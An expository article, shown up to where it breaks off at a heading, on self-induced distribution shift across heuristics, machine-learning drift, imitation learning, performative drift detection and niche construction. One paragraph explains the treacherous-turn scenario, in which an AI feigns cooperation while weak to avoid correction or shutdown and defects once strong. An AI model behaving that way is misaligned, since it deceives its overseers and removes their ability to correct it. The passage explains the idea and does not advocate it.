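# Self-induced distribution shift: when agents change the environments they were fitted to

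## Rules fitted to an environment, and what happens when it changes

Self-induced distribution shift occurs when an agent's or a model's outputs change the inputs it receives, or what follows from those inputs. Biologists, psychologists and machine-learning researchers have each studied it, mostly under different names. The subject rests on a simpler idea, that a rule for acting may work well only because of the environment it developed in.

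A heuristic is a simple rule, learned or evolved, that works by relying on regularities of a particular environment. "Eat what tastes sweet" is an example. Most newborn mammals, including human babies, show a liking for sweetness in their faces and in how they suck, according to *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Sweet Taste Liking and Related Traits* (2025), a study of twins. The rule works because sugar carries energy and sweet things are rarely poisonous, and because in nature sweetness comes mostly from honey and fruit, as *The Human Sweet Tooth* explains. Where food was scarce, a strong liking for sweetness led people to eat ripe fruit as soon as they found it, before it spoiled or somebody else took it, according to *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* (2026). The rule contains nothing about calories or poison, so it can't compensate if these regularities disappear.

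### Ecological rationality

In the 1950s Herbert Simon proposed replacing the perfectly informed chooser of economic theory with one whose behaviour suits the information and computing power that organisms really have "in the kinds of environments in which such organisms exist" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*). He later compared this bounded rationality to a pair of scissors, in which one blade is the structure of the task and the other is the limits of the mind, so explaining behaviour requires studying both.

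The psychologists Peter Todd and Gerd Gigerenzer studied the neglected role of the environment. In *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart* (2000), they call a heuristic ecologically rational to the degree that it is adapted to the structure of an environment. So we can judge whether a rule is good only for a specified environment.

Their best-known case is the recognition heuristic, which predicts that if you recognise only one of two tennis players, that player will win. *Environments That Make Us Smart* (Todd and Gigerenzer, 2007) reports that novices' predictions agree with this rule about 90% of the time. For the men's matches at Wimbledon in 2003, the novices' pooled recognition picked the winner in 72% of cases, against 69% for the tournament experts' ratings. A three-point margin in one tournament is weak evidence that recognition beats expertise, but it is striking that people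 who knew so little did about as well as experts. Recognition worked because people talk about winners, and novices learn players' names from that talk. The rule fails for judging the size of Chernobyl, which is famous for its nuclear accident rather than its population, and few people who know this apply the rule there.

Another of their heuristics, Take The Best, works better in some environments than in others. A person using it to choose between two options checks cues one at a time, starting with the most reliable, and decides by the first cue that separates the options. Todd and Gigerenzer compared it with multiple regression, a statistical method that weighs all the cues together, on 20 data sets. On the data used for fitting, regression was right 77% of the time and Take The Best 75%. On new data, Take The Best was right 71% of the time and regression 68%, although Take The Best used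 2.4 cues on average and regression 7.7. Take The Best does well when each cue is much more informative than the next, but it does worse than adding up the cues when they are all about equally useful.

A change of environment can also change what people do even when they keep following the same rule. In the United States, 28% of people become potential organ donors, compared with 99.9% in France. Todd and Gigerenzer attribute the difference to most people in both countries sticking with the default, which is not to donate in most American states and to donate in France.

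A rule that works in an environment did not necessarily evolve there. Mastrogiorgio, Felin and colleagues (2022) make this point in *More Thumbs Than Rules* with the gaze heuristic, by which a player catches a ball by moving so as to keep the angle of gaze to it constant. Predators were catching prey that way long before anybody played football. How well a rule works now therefore doesn't show what it was fitted to, since a rule can work well in a new environment or badly in the one it was fitted to.

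### Training data and distribution shift

A version of this problem arises in machine learning, where a model is a rule that a computer extracts from examples, called the training data. The examples come from a training distribution, which describes how often each kind of input occurs and which answer goes with it. Developers often assume that the inputs a model receives in use will come from this distribution too. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) call this the "closed-world assumption" in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, and it often fails once a system leaves the laboratory. A distribution shift is a change, after fitting, in how often an agent or model encounters various inputs or in what follows from them.

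In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(*x*), changes, while p(*y*|*x*), the probability that *y* is the right answer given the input *x*, stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime pictures and then used at night. The pictures are darker, but the right label for a pedestrian is the same. In concept shift, p(*x*) stays the same and p(*y*|*x*) changes, so the same input now has a different right answer.

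Todd and Gigerenzer describe a decision tree that sorts heart-attack patients by risk using at most three questions. Patients with systolic blood pressure below 91 are classed as high risk. Of the rest, those under 62.5 years old are classed as low risk, and older patients are classified by whether they have sinus tachycardia, a fast heartbeat. If the town around the hospital ages, more patients will reach the heartbeat question, but the same readings will still indicate the same risk. This is called covariate shift. Concept shift would occur if a new drug made low blood pressure much less dangerous, because the same patients would arrive with the same readings but "high risk" would now be the wrong label for some of them.

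Sweetness has undergone both kinds of shift. Antifreeze changed the right response to a sweet taste, because it contains ethylene glycol, which is sweet and poisonous. *The Human Sweet Tooth* attributes a large proportion of accidental poisoning deaths in dogs to ethylene glycol. Cheap refined sugar mainly changed how often people encounter sweet food. Like most real shifts, though, it is mixed, since the right response to another sweet thing has arguably also changed for someone who has already eaten enough.

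For a system that acts, the rule is a policy, a mapping from the agent's state to the action it takes. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns its policy by trying actions and receiving rewards, so there are no labelled right answers to go out of date, but the distinction still applies. Nightfall changes what a self-driving car's cameras pick up but not how the car handles. If the tyres lose grip, the car takes longer to stop, and a policy fitted to the old grip may brake too late.

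### Evolutionary mismatch

Biologists call a related problem "mismatch". *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch* (Cofnas, 2016) defines it as a deviation in the environment that leaves a biological trait unable, or less able, to produce its selected effects, meaning the effects that led natural selection to favour the trait. For example, the peppered moth's white, black-spotted wings hid it against lichen-covered trees. In the nineteenth century, factory smoke killed the lichen in parts of England and exposed dark bark, against which the same wings no longer hid the moths.

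Cofnas distinguishes four ways this can happen. A trait may fail to develop, as when thalidomide in the womb impairs the growth of arms and hands. It may develop normally but have no effect, like the moth's wings. The organism may misread its surroundings. Or it may respond in a way that no longer achieves anything, as when a cat living in a flat stalks shadows and pounces on string but eats from a dish.

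Cofnas's clearest example of misreading involves certain marine bacteria of the northern hemisphere. They carry tiny magnets that pull them towards geomagnetic north, which there is also downwards, away from the oxygen-rich surface water they need to avoid. In the southern hemisphere, the same pull would lead them up into that water. A machine-learning researcher would call this concept shift, because the input is the same but the right response has reversed. Cofnas also counts food sweetened with refined sugar as a source of misreading, because it is a supernormal stimulus, meaning a natural cue at more than its natural strength.

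Under this definition, mismatch need not be harmful. Cofnas gives the example of a mouse that has mechanisms for escaping from cats but lives where there are none. The mechanisms cannot do what selection favoured them for, but the mouse is better off. Cofnas is arguing against Lloyd, Wilson and Sober, who restrict the word to harmful cases. His objection is fair, because a definition that requires harm cannot help anyone find out whether a new environment is harmful. But a definition in terms of selected effects does not measure how much an organism loses, and it does not apply directly to a model that was not produced by natural selection.

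Griffiths and Bourrat (2023), in *Integrating evolutionary, developmental and physiological mismatch*, offer a more general scheme. It compares how well an organism's phenotype, meaning its observable traits, does in an actual environment and in a reference environment, by some measure of success, usually fitness. The phenotype is mismatched if it does worse in the actual environment. The measure could also be a model's accuracy or an agent's reward. One problem with the scheme is that a phenotype may do worse in a new environment simply because that environment is harder to live in.

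### Shift, loss of performance and mismatch

Mismatch is the performance an agent, whether evolved or trained, loses because its rules were fitted to conditions other than those it now faces. To claim mismatch is to claim that the agent performs worse than it would with a better-fitted rule. People often confuse this with the claims that the environment has changed or that performance has fallen.

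A rule may work just as well after its environment changes. Todd and Gigerenzer argue in their précis that simple heuristics often survive a moderate change because they use only the strongest cues, which tend to last. For example, April brings showers to northern places year after year. The flowers of May depend on temperature, rainfall, seeds and pests, and a rule that took account of all of these could go wrong in more ways.

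Performance may also fall without any mismatch. In a drought every forager finds less food, even one whose habits are perfectly suited to drought. Some pictures taken at night are too dark for any model to classify. Conservation biologists face the same ambiguity. *Conservation through the lens of (mal)adaptation* (2019) distinguishes absolute maladaptation, in which a population's average fitness is too low for it to replace its members, from relative maladaptation, in which its average fitness is lower than a reference population's. A shrinking population is absolutely maladapted even if no other population could do better in its place.

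An error also doesn't show that the environment has changed. Griffiths and Bourrat describe a water flea that grows defensive armour in response to the chemical traces of predators, then ends up in a pool without any. It would have done better to use those resources for reproduction. But the flea may have followed the best possible rule in a normal environment, because the traces are an imperfect guide and even an optimal rule goes wrong at a predictable rate. Griffiths and Bourrat call this a "simple developmental" mismatch, since the flea's body does not suit its pool. It is not a mismatch in the sense defined above, because no rule using the same traces would do better on average.

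The invented scores below, for a rule that was the best available before the change, show how the quantities come apart.

| What happens | Score before | Score now | Score now of a rule fitted to the new conditions | Change in performance | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The old cues still work | 90 | 90 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| The task becomes harder for every rule | 90 | 75 | 75 | −15 | 0 |
| The task becomes harder and the old rule fits it badly | 90 | 75 | 85 | −15 | 10 |
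| The task becomes easier but the old rule wastes effort | 90 | 95 | 99 | +5 | 4 |

The bottom row shows the mouse's situation without cats. If keeping watch takes time or leaves it with less food, a mouse that never kept watch would do even better, so there is a mismatch even though the mouse's life has improved.

Evolutionary biology has a measure close to the one in the last column. *Interacting Effects of Phenotypic Plasticity and Evolution on Population Persistence* (2011) uses "lag" for the distance between a population's average phenotype and the current optimum, and "lag load" for the resulting relative drop in average fitness. *Substitution load revisited* (2025) defines the load as the fitness of the optimal genotype minus the average fitness, divided by the fitness of the optimal genotype. If the optimal genotype would leave 2 offspring and the average is 1.5, the load is a quarter.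 Both fitness values are for the same environment, so hardship that affects every genotype alike does not count as load.

The choice of comparison affects measurements of mismatch. *Evolutionary mismatch along salinity gradients in a Neotropical water strider* (2021) uses two comparisons. The first compares a native population with a foreign one at the native population's site, which holds the environment fixed. The second compares the fitness of a brackish-water population in its home habitat with that of the ancestral freshwater population in its own habitat. This second comparison also includes any hardship that brackish water would impose on even a well-adapted strider, so it may overstate the mismatch.

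The better-fitted rule is often hard to obtain. An engineer can train a second model on data from the new conditions and compare it with the first, but a biologist may have nothing to compare with, since the optimal genotype in the formula for lag load is theoretical and may not exist in the population.

The sweet tooth is an example of a trait fitted to an earlier environment. Manus (2018), in *Evolutionary mismatch*, attributes weight gain in industrial societies to bodies that evolved to extract and store energy efficiently and now meet plentiful, calorie-dense food and little need for exertion. This is plausible, and evolution is slow enough for such a mismatch to persist, which biologists call adaptive lag. But while the rise in obesity shows that people's eating serves them less well than it did, it does not show how much of that decline comes from an outdated appetite. *Is eating behavior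 manipulated by the gastrointestinal microbiota?* (2014) argues that past scarcity is not enough to explain unhealthy eating, and considers gut microbes as a further cause.

### Where the change comes from

In most of these examples, including the moths on blackened trees, the agent did not cause the change. Hodge and colleagues' list of sources of covariate shift also leaves out the model's own outputs. The four sources they give are faults in the hardware or software, weather beyond what the designers expected, unrepresentative training data, and use in places the designers did not intend, such as an American car on British roads.

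An agent's own actions can change the environment its rules were fitted to. For any agent with a policy, the next state depends partly on the action it has just taken. Todd and Gigerenzer give the examples of drivers looking for parking, whose choices shape the pattern of free and taken spaces that later drivers search, and of people who move to big cities because they are big, which makes them bigger. More speculatively, Cofnas suggests that people evolved a liking for green, open savannah and recreate it in exaggerated form as the suburban lawn, which they keep green with chemicals that can damage their health. If he is right, the preference helped create the environment in which it now misleads them.

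A rule fitted to one environment may perform worse, equally well, or better in another. The discussion so far applies whatever caused the change. What happens when the agent itself causes it?

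## What counts as a shift the agent caused itself

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) coined the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for self-induced shift and explains it with two systems for cars. One predicts crashes and has learned only from summer data. In winter it encounters snowy roads, but this shift is exogenous because the snow would have fallen without the system. The other system warns drivers of imminent collisions. If it works well, drivers brake in time and the predicted crashes don't happen. A short gap and a high closing speed used to lead to a crash, but now they often don't because of the system's own warnings.

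The collision alert also does what its designers wanted. Krueger and colleagues say that self-induced shift is neither good nor bad in itself, and they judge each case by whether the change serves the system's intended goal. Their example of an undesirable shift is a news recommender whose developers score it on how accurately it predicts clicks. The score can rise because the recommender predicts better or because its readership becomes easier to predict. Inflammatory stories may attract readers with extreme views and put off moderate ones, which is covariate shift. People may also find a false story more believable once they have already seen it, so the same reader clicks on different things, which is concept shift.

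In supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, the closed-world assumption rules out any effect of the model on its later inputs. In reinforcement learning, the agent is supposed to affect its later inputs, since it earns reward by moving to better states.

### The counterfactual test

A shift is self-induced if it would not have occurred had the agent behaved otherwise. The snow doesn't count because it would have come anyway, but the absence of crashes does because the agent's behavior prevented them. Applying this counterfactual test to less obvious cases requires deciding what "otherwise" means.

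Zaichyk (2025), in *Learning under Distributional Drift*, gives a formal version. Let θₜ be the state of the environment at time *t*, which fixes the distribution of the data at that time. The next state is

θₜ₊₁ = F(θₜ, uₜ, ηₜ),

where uₜ is the agent's action and ηₜ stands for all influences from outside. The exogenous drift is the distance from θₜ to F(θₜ, 0, ηₜ), the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing. A separate term measures the movement due to the action. In the simplest example, θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + Auₜ + Bηₜ, and if A is zero the agent has no effect on its own data.

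The two contributions can cancel. If outside influences would move the environment 3 units one way and the agent's action moves it 3 units back, the environment stays where it was, and the agent meets no shift despite its large effect. Zaichyk adds the sizes of the contributions to get a "drift budget", which is 6 units here if both carry equal weight. This budget is an upper limit on the environment's movement, which in this example is zero.

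Doing nothing is not always a possible baseline. A recommender, for example, has to show its users something. Showing the newest items first and showing random items are both reasonable baselines, but they could give different estimates of how far the recommender has changed its users' tastes. Anyone who claims that a shift is self-induced should therefore say which alternative behaviour they are comparing against.

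### New states and changed responses

There are two kinds of self-induced shift. The agent may reach different states of a world that works as it did before, or it may change how the world responds. A driving agent that wanders onto the verge has only changed the car's position. Its experience is incomplete there, but what it learned about the road is still true. If the agent brakes hard every day, it wears the tyres smooth, and the same pressure on the pedal then stops the car less quickly, so some of what it learned is no longer true.

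*Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, 2026) uses a related distinction to classify shifts in data streams. It separates changes in the variables that enter a causal model from outside, changes in the mechanisms inside the model, and some other kinds. In simulations, these kinds of shift had distinct effects on the data and on predictions. But they are defined by which part of the process changed, and an agent could cause a change in any part, so classifying a shift this way doesn't establish whether the agent caused it.

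The line between the two grades depends on how we describe the state. Let *s* be the car's position and speed, and *a* the pressure on the brake. The rule of this world is P(*s′*|*s*, *a*), the probability of each next state *s′*. Hard braking wears the tyres, which changes this probability, so the driver has changed how the world responds. If we add the depth of the tread, *w*, to the state, a single rule, P(*s′*, *w′*|*s*, *w*, *a*), covers both new and worn tyres. The same hard braking then only moves the car to new states, with a lower *w*. We can redescribe any change the agent makes in this way, because we can always add whatever it changed to the state.

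Researchers routinely treat a change the agent causes as a move to a new state under a fixed rule. In Zaichyk's model the function F never changes, so a recommender that reshapes its users' tastes is moving θ. For a model that predicts clicks from a user's profile, the same change in tastes means that the same profile can lead to different clicks. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) treats how a language model writes text in a similar way. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and each action adds one more token, which is a word or piece of a word. The model reaches new states as it writes, but the rule for getting to the next state stays the same.

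The state is best described by the information the policy receives. If the car has no sensor for tread depth, then once the tyres wear, the same readings and the same braking lead to a longer stop, so the controller faces an environment that responds differently. With a sensor, a controller could learn to brake earlier on worn tyres, provided that its training included some. Enlarging the state formally keeps the rule for how the environment responds constant, but it doesn't give the agent any experience of the new states.

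### A driver that leaves the road

Imitation learning is the best-studied case of an agent reaching unfamiliar states of an unchanged world. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, developers record what an expert does in each situation and fit a policy to the recordings. An expert driver stays near the middle of the road, so the recordings contain few views from its edge. When the cloned driver eventually steers slightly wrong, its camera shows a view that is rare in the recordings, so it steers worse and drifts further out. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, attribute the problem to the learned policy's influence on the inputs it is later tested on.

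They also proved a limit on the damage, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate. Let T be the horizon, meaning the number of steps in the task, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the learner's error rate, the probability that its action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states that the expert visits. If J(π) is the learner's expected total cost and J(π\*) the expert's, then

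J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + T²ε.

With an error rate of 0.01 over 100 steps, the bound T²ε is 100. The loss over 100 steps cannot exceed 100, so the bound allows for complete failure. If errors did not compound, and each mistake affected only one step, the extra loss would be Tε, which is 1.

That worst case is possible but peculiar. An average error rate of 0.01 over 100 steps could mean that the driver always makes a mistake at the first step and none at the other 99. If it can never recover from that first mistake, it fails at all 100. Ross and colleagues also cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts a sequence, using each output to predict the next. At the same error rate and length, his formula gives about 29 mistakes, far fewer than 100 but far more than 1.

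How much errors compound depends on whether the agent can recover. Suppose a wrong action adds at most *u* to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues show that a learner with error rate ε on the states it visits itself will have a total loss at most *u*Tε higher than the expert's. *u* may be 2 or 3 on a wide, empty road, but it may be as large as T on a cliff road, where the bound is no better than before.

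DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is an algorithm for getting a low error rate on the learner's own states. The expert drives first, and the learner fits a policy to the recordings. Then the learner drives, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The algorithm adds these labelled states to the data, fits a new policy to all of it, and repeats. The learner therefore trains on the states its own mistakes lead to. In theory, the extra cost then grows in proportion to the horizon rather than to its square, as long as *u* stays small.

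Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. A human demonstrated the steering. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps, because most laps were alike and none showed how to recover. DAgger added about 1,000 data points per lap, and after 15 rounds of training its policy never fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them and so never demonstrated how to get unstuck.

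The size of the effect depends on how much of the input the agent controls. In a third experiment by Ross and colleagues, a model read handwritten words one letter at a time, using its guess at each letter to help with the next. Training it on correct previous letters gave 83.6% accuracy, and DAgger gave only slightly more, 85.5%. They note that only a small part of the input, the previous guess, came from the model.

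Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that behaviour cloning is not bound to do badly on long tasks, as people had for years taken these results to mean. They study cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy for giving low probability to the expert's actions. How much reward the cloned policy loses relative to the expert depends on the chance that a run contains any mistake. They show that, for a given number of demonstrations, this chance need not grow with the length of the run, because a longer demonstration also carries more information about the expert's policy. The lost reward then grows at most in proportion to the length of the run. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with total reward scaled to be comparable across lengths, longer runs did not make the cloned policy do worse.

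Their result doesn't contradict Ross and Bagnell's bound, which takes the error rate as given. Their result also requires a learner that can represent the expert's policy exactly and uses one policy for all steps, and an expert that always does the same thing in the same state. For experts who act partly at random, growth with the square of the horizon can be unavoidable.

When the learner can't represent the expert's policy, errors can compound again. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, in this case, any method that trains on the sum of its errors at each step can fall short of the best available policy by a factor that grows with the horizon. This could happen to a driver whose model is too simple, or to one that can't use the history the expert relied on.

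When actions are continuous, as in steering, the error of a smooth, deterministic imitator can grow exponentially with the horizon, even in a system where disturbances die out by themselves. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove this in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*. They also find that more complex policies, such as ones that commit to several actions at a time, can avoid this growth, and so can demonstrations that cover a wider range of states. The exponential growth is also a worst case, and the walking robot, which has continuous actions too, didn't show it. Self-induced shift makes compounding errors possible, but how bad they get depends on the task, the data and the learner.

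### Ideas that resemble self-induced shift

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to become unreliable once people aim at it. In the extremal version, a proxy follows the real goal under ordinary conditions but stops following it in the extreme conditions that strong optimisation reaches. Sweetness is a proxy for energy, for example, but somebody who searched a modern kitchen for the sweetest substance might end up with pure saccharin, which provides none. If an agent then eats what it finds, it also causes its own shift to new states, so the two ideas overlap. They differ because extremal Goodhart is about how a proxy fails, while a self-induced shift need not involve a proxy or a failure. The cloned driver leaves the road through small errors, without optimising anything to an extreme. A proxy can also fail without a self-induced shift, as when a firm hires one person by test score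 and picks somebody who had seen the questions, but doesn't change any input it will receive later.

In the treacherous turn, a scenario described by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI system with goals its developers would reject cooperates while it is weak, because they could otherwise correct it or shut it down. Once it is strong enough to resist them, it pursues its goals openly. This need not be a failure under distribution shift, even though the system may have caused a shift by gaining power, because a policy of cooperating while weak and defecting when strong serves the system's own goals in both conditions. It can look like such a failure from outside because the system behaved well in testing and badly afterwards.

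Adversaries' adaptation to a rule is harder to separate from self-induced shift, because the adaptation is often an example of it. If a spam filter blocks a phrase, spammers stop using it. They would have had no reason to change their messages if the filter had let them through, so the shift is self-induced under the test. Other changes in spam, such as advertisements for a new product, would have happened anyway. An attacker who knows nothing about this filter may also use a disguise that works against most filters, and that shift is exogenous for this one.

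A spammer who obtains a copy of the filter can reword messages before the filter has classified any. No output from the filter caused the change, but the spammer would have written something else if the filter had a different policy. "Behaved otherwise" should therefore cover what the agent would do as well as what it has done. Adversaries, unlike drivers who heed a collision alert, want the rule to fail because they gain when it does, so the shifts they produce tend to cause mismatch.

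### A thermostat and a crowd of copies

A shift is a change from the conditions a rule was fitted to. A thermostat that turns on the heating when a room falls below a set temperature affects the temperatures it measures, but it doesn't cause a shift, because its designers expected a heated room. In winter it prevents a shift, since the room would become far colder without it. This is the case in which the two contributions in Zaichyk's model cancel. If somebody fits a radiator right beneath the thermostat, however, the heating warms the sensor first and switches off while the room is still cold. The thermostat's own output has then changed how its readings relate to the room's temperature, and that relation no longer matches the one the rule was fitted to.

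The test also gives different results for one agent and for many copies of it. For example, a navigation app running on a million phones might send drivers down a side street to avoid a jam, and the side street then jams too. The street would still have jammed if one phone had given different advice, so the shift is exogenous for that phone. But a different policy would have changed the advice on every phone, and the street might have stayed clear. The policy is the better unit for questions about mismatch, because it is what the developers fitted and what now fits badly. The single copy is the right unit when the question is what one copy can achieve by acting differently.

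The counterfactual test misses causes when two agents each do enough to produce a shift and we test them one at a time. For example, two rival apps might each send enough drivers down a street to block it. Removing either app would still leave a jam, even though they caused it together. Applying the test to both apps together identifies them as the cause, but doesn't divide the responsibility between them.

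### Detecting self-induced shift in data

In practice, nobody can rerun history with a different model. Even checking how well drift detectors work is hard, because real data come without a record of when the underlying process changed. *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* (2026) notes that researchers therefore rely almost entirely on synthetic data. Finding the cause of a shift is harder still. Zaichyk proves that a model's past performance alone may not be enough to identify how drift will affect its performance at the next step.

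*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) describes an experimental test for whether a model's predictions cause drift. The paper calls drift caused by the predictions "performative drift" and all other drift "intrinsic drift". The method, CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection, first replaces the model's predictions with an arbitrary pattern. It divides the range of one feature into bands and predicts class 1 in some bands and class 0 in the others, regardless of the true class. It swaps the two predicted classes after every fixed number of cases (1,000 by default) until the experiment ends.

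Suppose approving a certain kind of loan applicant attracts more applicants of the same kind. Cases of that kind should then become more common while the pattern approves them, and that growth should stop after the swap. For each period between swaps, the method compares the first 100 cases with the last 100 and calculates the change in each class's density. A statistical test then compares the changes under correct predictions with those under incorrect ones. Outside events are unlikely to follow the timing of the swaps, so the method can separate the drift they cause from the drift caused by the predictions.

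Gower-Winter and colleagues ran most of their tests on simulated streams of 100,000 cases, with 50 repetitions for each setting. The method reliably detected strong performative drift, and longer periods between swaps improved detection. When there was no performative drift, it still reported some in 0% to 20% of runs. They consider this rate low, but the threshold for the statistical test was 1%, so an alarm is weaker evidence than the threshold suggests.

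They compared it with two standard detectors paired with a simple classifier. ADWIN, which monitors the inputs, detected drift better than the new method but can't distinguish a performative cause from an intrinsic one. DDM, which raises an alarm when a model's error rate goes up, detected no drift in any of the tests. The drift in these simulations did not make the model less accurate and could even make it more accurate, so monitoring only for falling accuracy will miss self-induced shifts of this kind.

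No real dataset with known performative drift existed, so the researchers added artificial drift to three real datasets, which covered drinking water safety, loan approvals and credit card fraud. Detection was nearly perfect on the first two except when the drift was very weak. It failed completely on the credit card data because only 0.172% of the transactions were fraudulent. This is a serious gap, since fraud is one of the areas where one would most expect people to adapt to a model.

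The method also fails if sudden outside changes happen more often than the swaps, and a group of cases that drifts from one band to another between swaps can cause a false alarm or hide a real effect. It works badly, too, once the model has shaped its inputs. In one set of simulations, detection fell from 100% to 58% when a simple classifier handled a quarter of the cases, and to 4% when it handled half, because the classifier had quickly pushed the stream into a state where its predictions caused no further change. The greatest practical obstacle is that the experiment requires deliberately wrong predictions. A bank might accept them for a small sample of loans, but a hospital could hardly accept them for diagnoses.

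## Niche construction: organisms that change what they are adapted to

Biologists study self-induced shift as niche construction, where natural selection fits the organism to its environment. An earthworm's body and habits, for example, are adapted to a certain kind of soil, which its burrowing then changes. Laland and Sterelny (2006), in *Seven Reasons (Not) to Neglect Niche Construction*, define the process as organisms modifying their own or one another's niches through their metabolism, activities and choices. The definition includes choices because an animal that moves to a new habitat also changes the conditions it meets.

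### From Lewontin to the 2003 book

Richard Lewontin argued in essays from 1982 and 1983 that organisms construct their environments "out of the bits and pieces of the external world". *Niche Construction Theory and Archaeology* (Laland and O'Brien, 2010) quotes these essays. Lewontin was objecting to the usual account of adaptation, in which the environment sets a problem, organisms put forward solutions, and selection picks the best. Evolutionary biologists have mostly described adaptation as one-way, and George Williams still wrote in 1992 that "organisms adapt to their environment, never vice versa".

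Most readers took these essays as part of Lewontin's wider criticism of adaptationism, the habit of explaining traits as adaptations. According to *An introduction to niche construction theory*, the Oxford biologist John Odling-Smee coined the term "niche construction" in 1988 and was the first to argue that it is an evolutionary process in its own right. In 2003 he, Kevin Laland and Marcus Feldman published *Niche Construction: The Neglected Process in Evolution*, in which they ranked niche construction second only to natural selection. In their review, *Niche Markets*, Manning and Godfray (2004) called the book a work of advocacy and its claims bold.

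The theory centres on a feedback loop, and the beaver is the usual example. Selection favours beavers that build dams. A dam makes a lake, which changes the river's flow, the cycling of nutrients and the plants that grow nearby. These changes alter selection on many of the beaver's other traits, and as those traits evolve, they may in turn affect how beavers build. Earlier biologists had studied the dam as a product of selection, and the 2003 book drew attention to it as a cause of selection on traits unrelated to building.

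A changed environment can outlast the animals that changed it. Families of beavers often maintain a dam for decades, and a termite mound can last for many generations of termites, so the young inherit a lake or a mound along with their parents' genes. Odling-Smee called this "ecological inheritance".

Niche construction can begin with a behaviour that is learned rather than genetically specified. Laland and Brown, in *Niche Construction, Human Behavior, and the Adaptive-Lag Hypothesis* (2006), give the example of the Galápagos woodpecker finch, which learns by itself to dig insects out of bark with a cactus spine. They say that because of this habit, selection now favours a beak suited to holding tools over one suited to pecking wood.

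### Cancelling a change and starting one

Counteractive niche construction neutralises an earlier change in selection, and inceptive niche construction starts a new one. Organisms can do either by physically altering a place or by moving. Laland and O'Brien reproduce these examples from the 2003 book:

| | Altering a place | Moving |
|---|---|---|
| Inceptive | Leaving waste in the surroundings | Invading a new habitat |
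| Counteractive | Regulating the temperature of a nest | Migrating with the seasons |

A termite mound is counteractive because it prevents a shift in temperature that would otherwise occur. Fine galleries run through its thick outer wall, and experiments have found that the temperature varies much less inside than outside. The larvae therefore live within a narrow range of temperatures that suits them.

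Earthworms have done both inceptive and counteractive niche construction. Their ancestors moved from water onto land long ago, which was inceptive because it exposed them to very different conditions. But earthworms still have much of the physiology of an aquatic animal. Laland and Brown explain that tunnelling and casting make the soil hold its water less tightly, so the worms can draw large amounts of it into their bodies. This counteracts the effects of the move, and selection has continued to favour a body suited to water.

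A single structure can be counteractive for one trait and inceptive for another. A termite mound reduces selection on termites for tolerating heat and cold, but also creates selection for repairing and defending it well. Whether building has reduced an organism's mismatch with its environment therefore depends on the trait.

### Momentum, inertia and sudden reversals

Population geneticists model the loop with two genes. Variants of the first gene, called alleles, affect how much an organism adds to some resource, such as topsoil. Alleles of the second, the "recipient" gene, do better or worse depending on how much of the resource there is. Because the resource builds up over generations, selection on the recipient gene depends on what both earlier generations and the present one have added.

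The invented figures below show the consequences. The resource equals the average share of builders over the last five generations. Recipient allele A is favourable when the resource is above 0.5 and harmful when it is below 0.5. Nobody builds before generation 1. The share of builders then rises by 0.2 each generation until everybody builds in generation 5, and falls by 0.2 each generation after that. Real alleles usually spread far more slowly.

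| Generation | Share of builders | Resource | Selection on allele A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.24 | Against |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.60 | For |
| 7 | 0.6 | 0.76 | For |
| 9 | 0.2 | 0.60 | For |
| 10 | 0.0 | 0.40 | Against |

Generations 3 and 7 have the same share of builders, but selection on A acts in opposite directions because the soil's history differs. Building declines from generation 6, yet A keeps spreading through generation 9. Biologists call this momentum, meaning that a population keeps evolving in the same direction after the selection that started the change has stopped or reversed.

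Inertia means that a population shows no noticeable response to new selection for many generations, partly because selection works slowly on rare alleles. In the simplest model, an allele that gives its carriers a 10% advantage takes about 49 generations to go from one in a thousand to one in ten, and about 46 more to reach nine in ten. An observer might notice almost no change during the first 49 generations. Momentum prolongs this delay, because the longer A spreads, the rarer its rival becomes before selection starts to favour the rival.

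Selection can reverse suddenly when the resource crosses a threshold. In the invented example, the resource continues its steady decline by one small step between generations 9 and 10, but selection on A changes sign. Laland and Sterelny also report that populations in these models sometimes evolve in the opposite direction to the one favored by selection from outside. If the outside environment puts carriers of an allele at a 5% disadvantage but rich soil gives them an 8% advantage, the allele still spreads.

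While A spreads in generations 6 to 9, it is still the better allele for the existing soil, so momentum alone does not cause mismatch. The mismatch begins in generation 10, when the soil has become poor and most of the population may carry A. The delay makes the mismatch larger, and inertia then makes it last.

*Buchnera*, bacteria that live inside aphids, have come to depend on a resource that the aphids construct. The aphids alter their host plants so that the sap contains more cysteine, an amino acid. *Buchnera* have a gene for making cysteine, but Laland and Sterelny suggest that the extra cysteine weakened selection on this gene, so that it accumulated mutations that disabled it. The bacteria fit their surroundings as long as the aphids keep changing the plants.

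These results come from specialised models with two genes, but Laland and Sterelny say the results agree with those of models built on other methods. *Niche construction in quantitative traits* extends the approach to traits that vary continuously, by linking a trait that creates a resource to another whose expression the resource affects. The models show that lags and reversals can happen, but finding out how often they happen in nature requires measurements of real populations.

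### Has technology outrun human adaptation?

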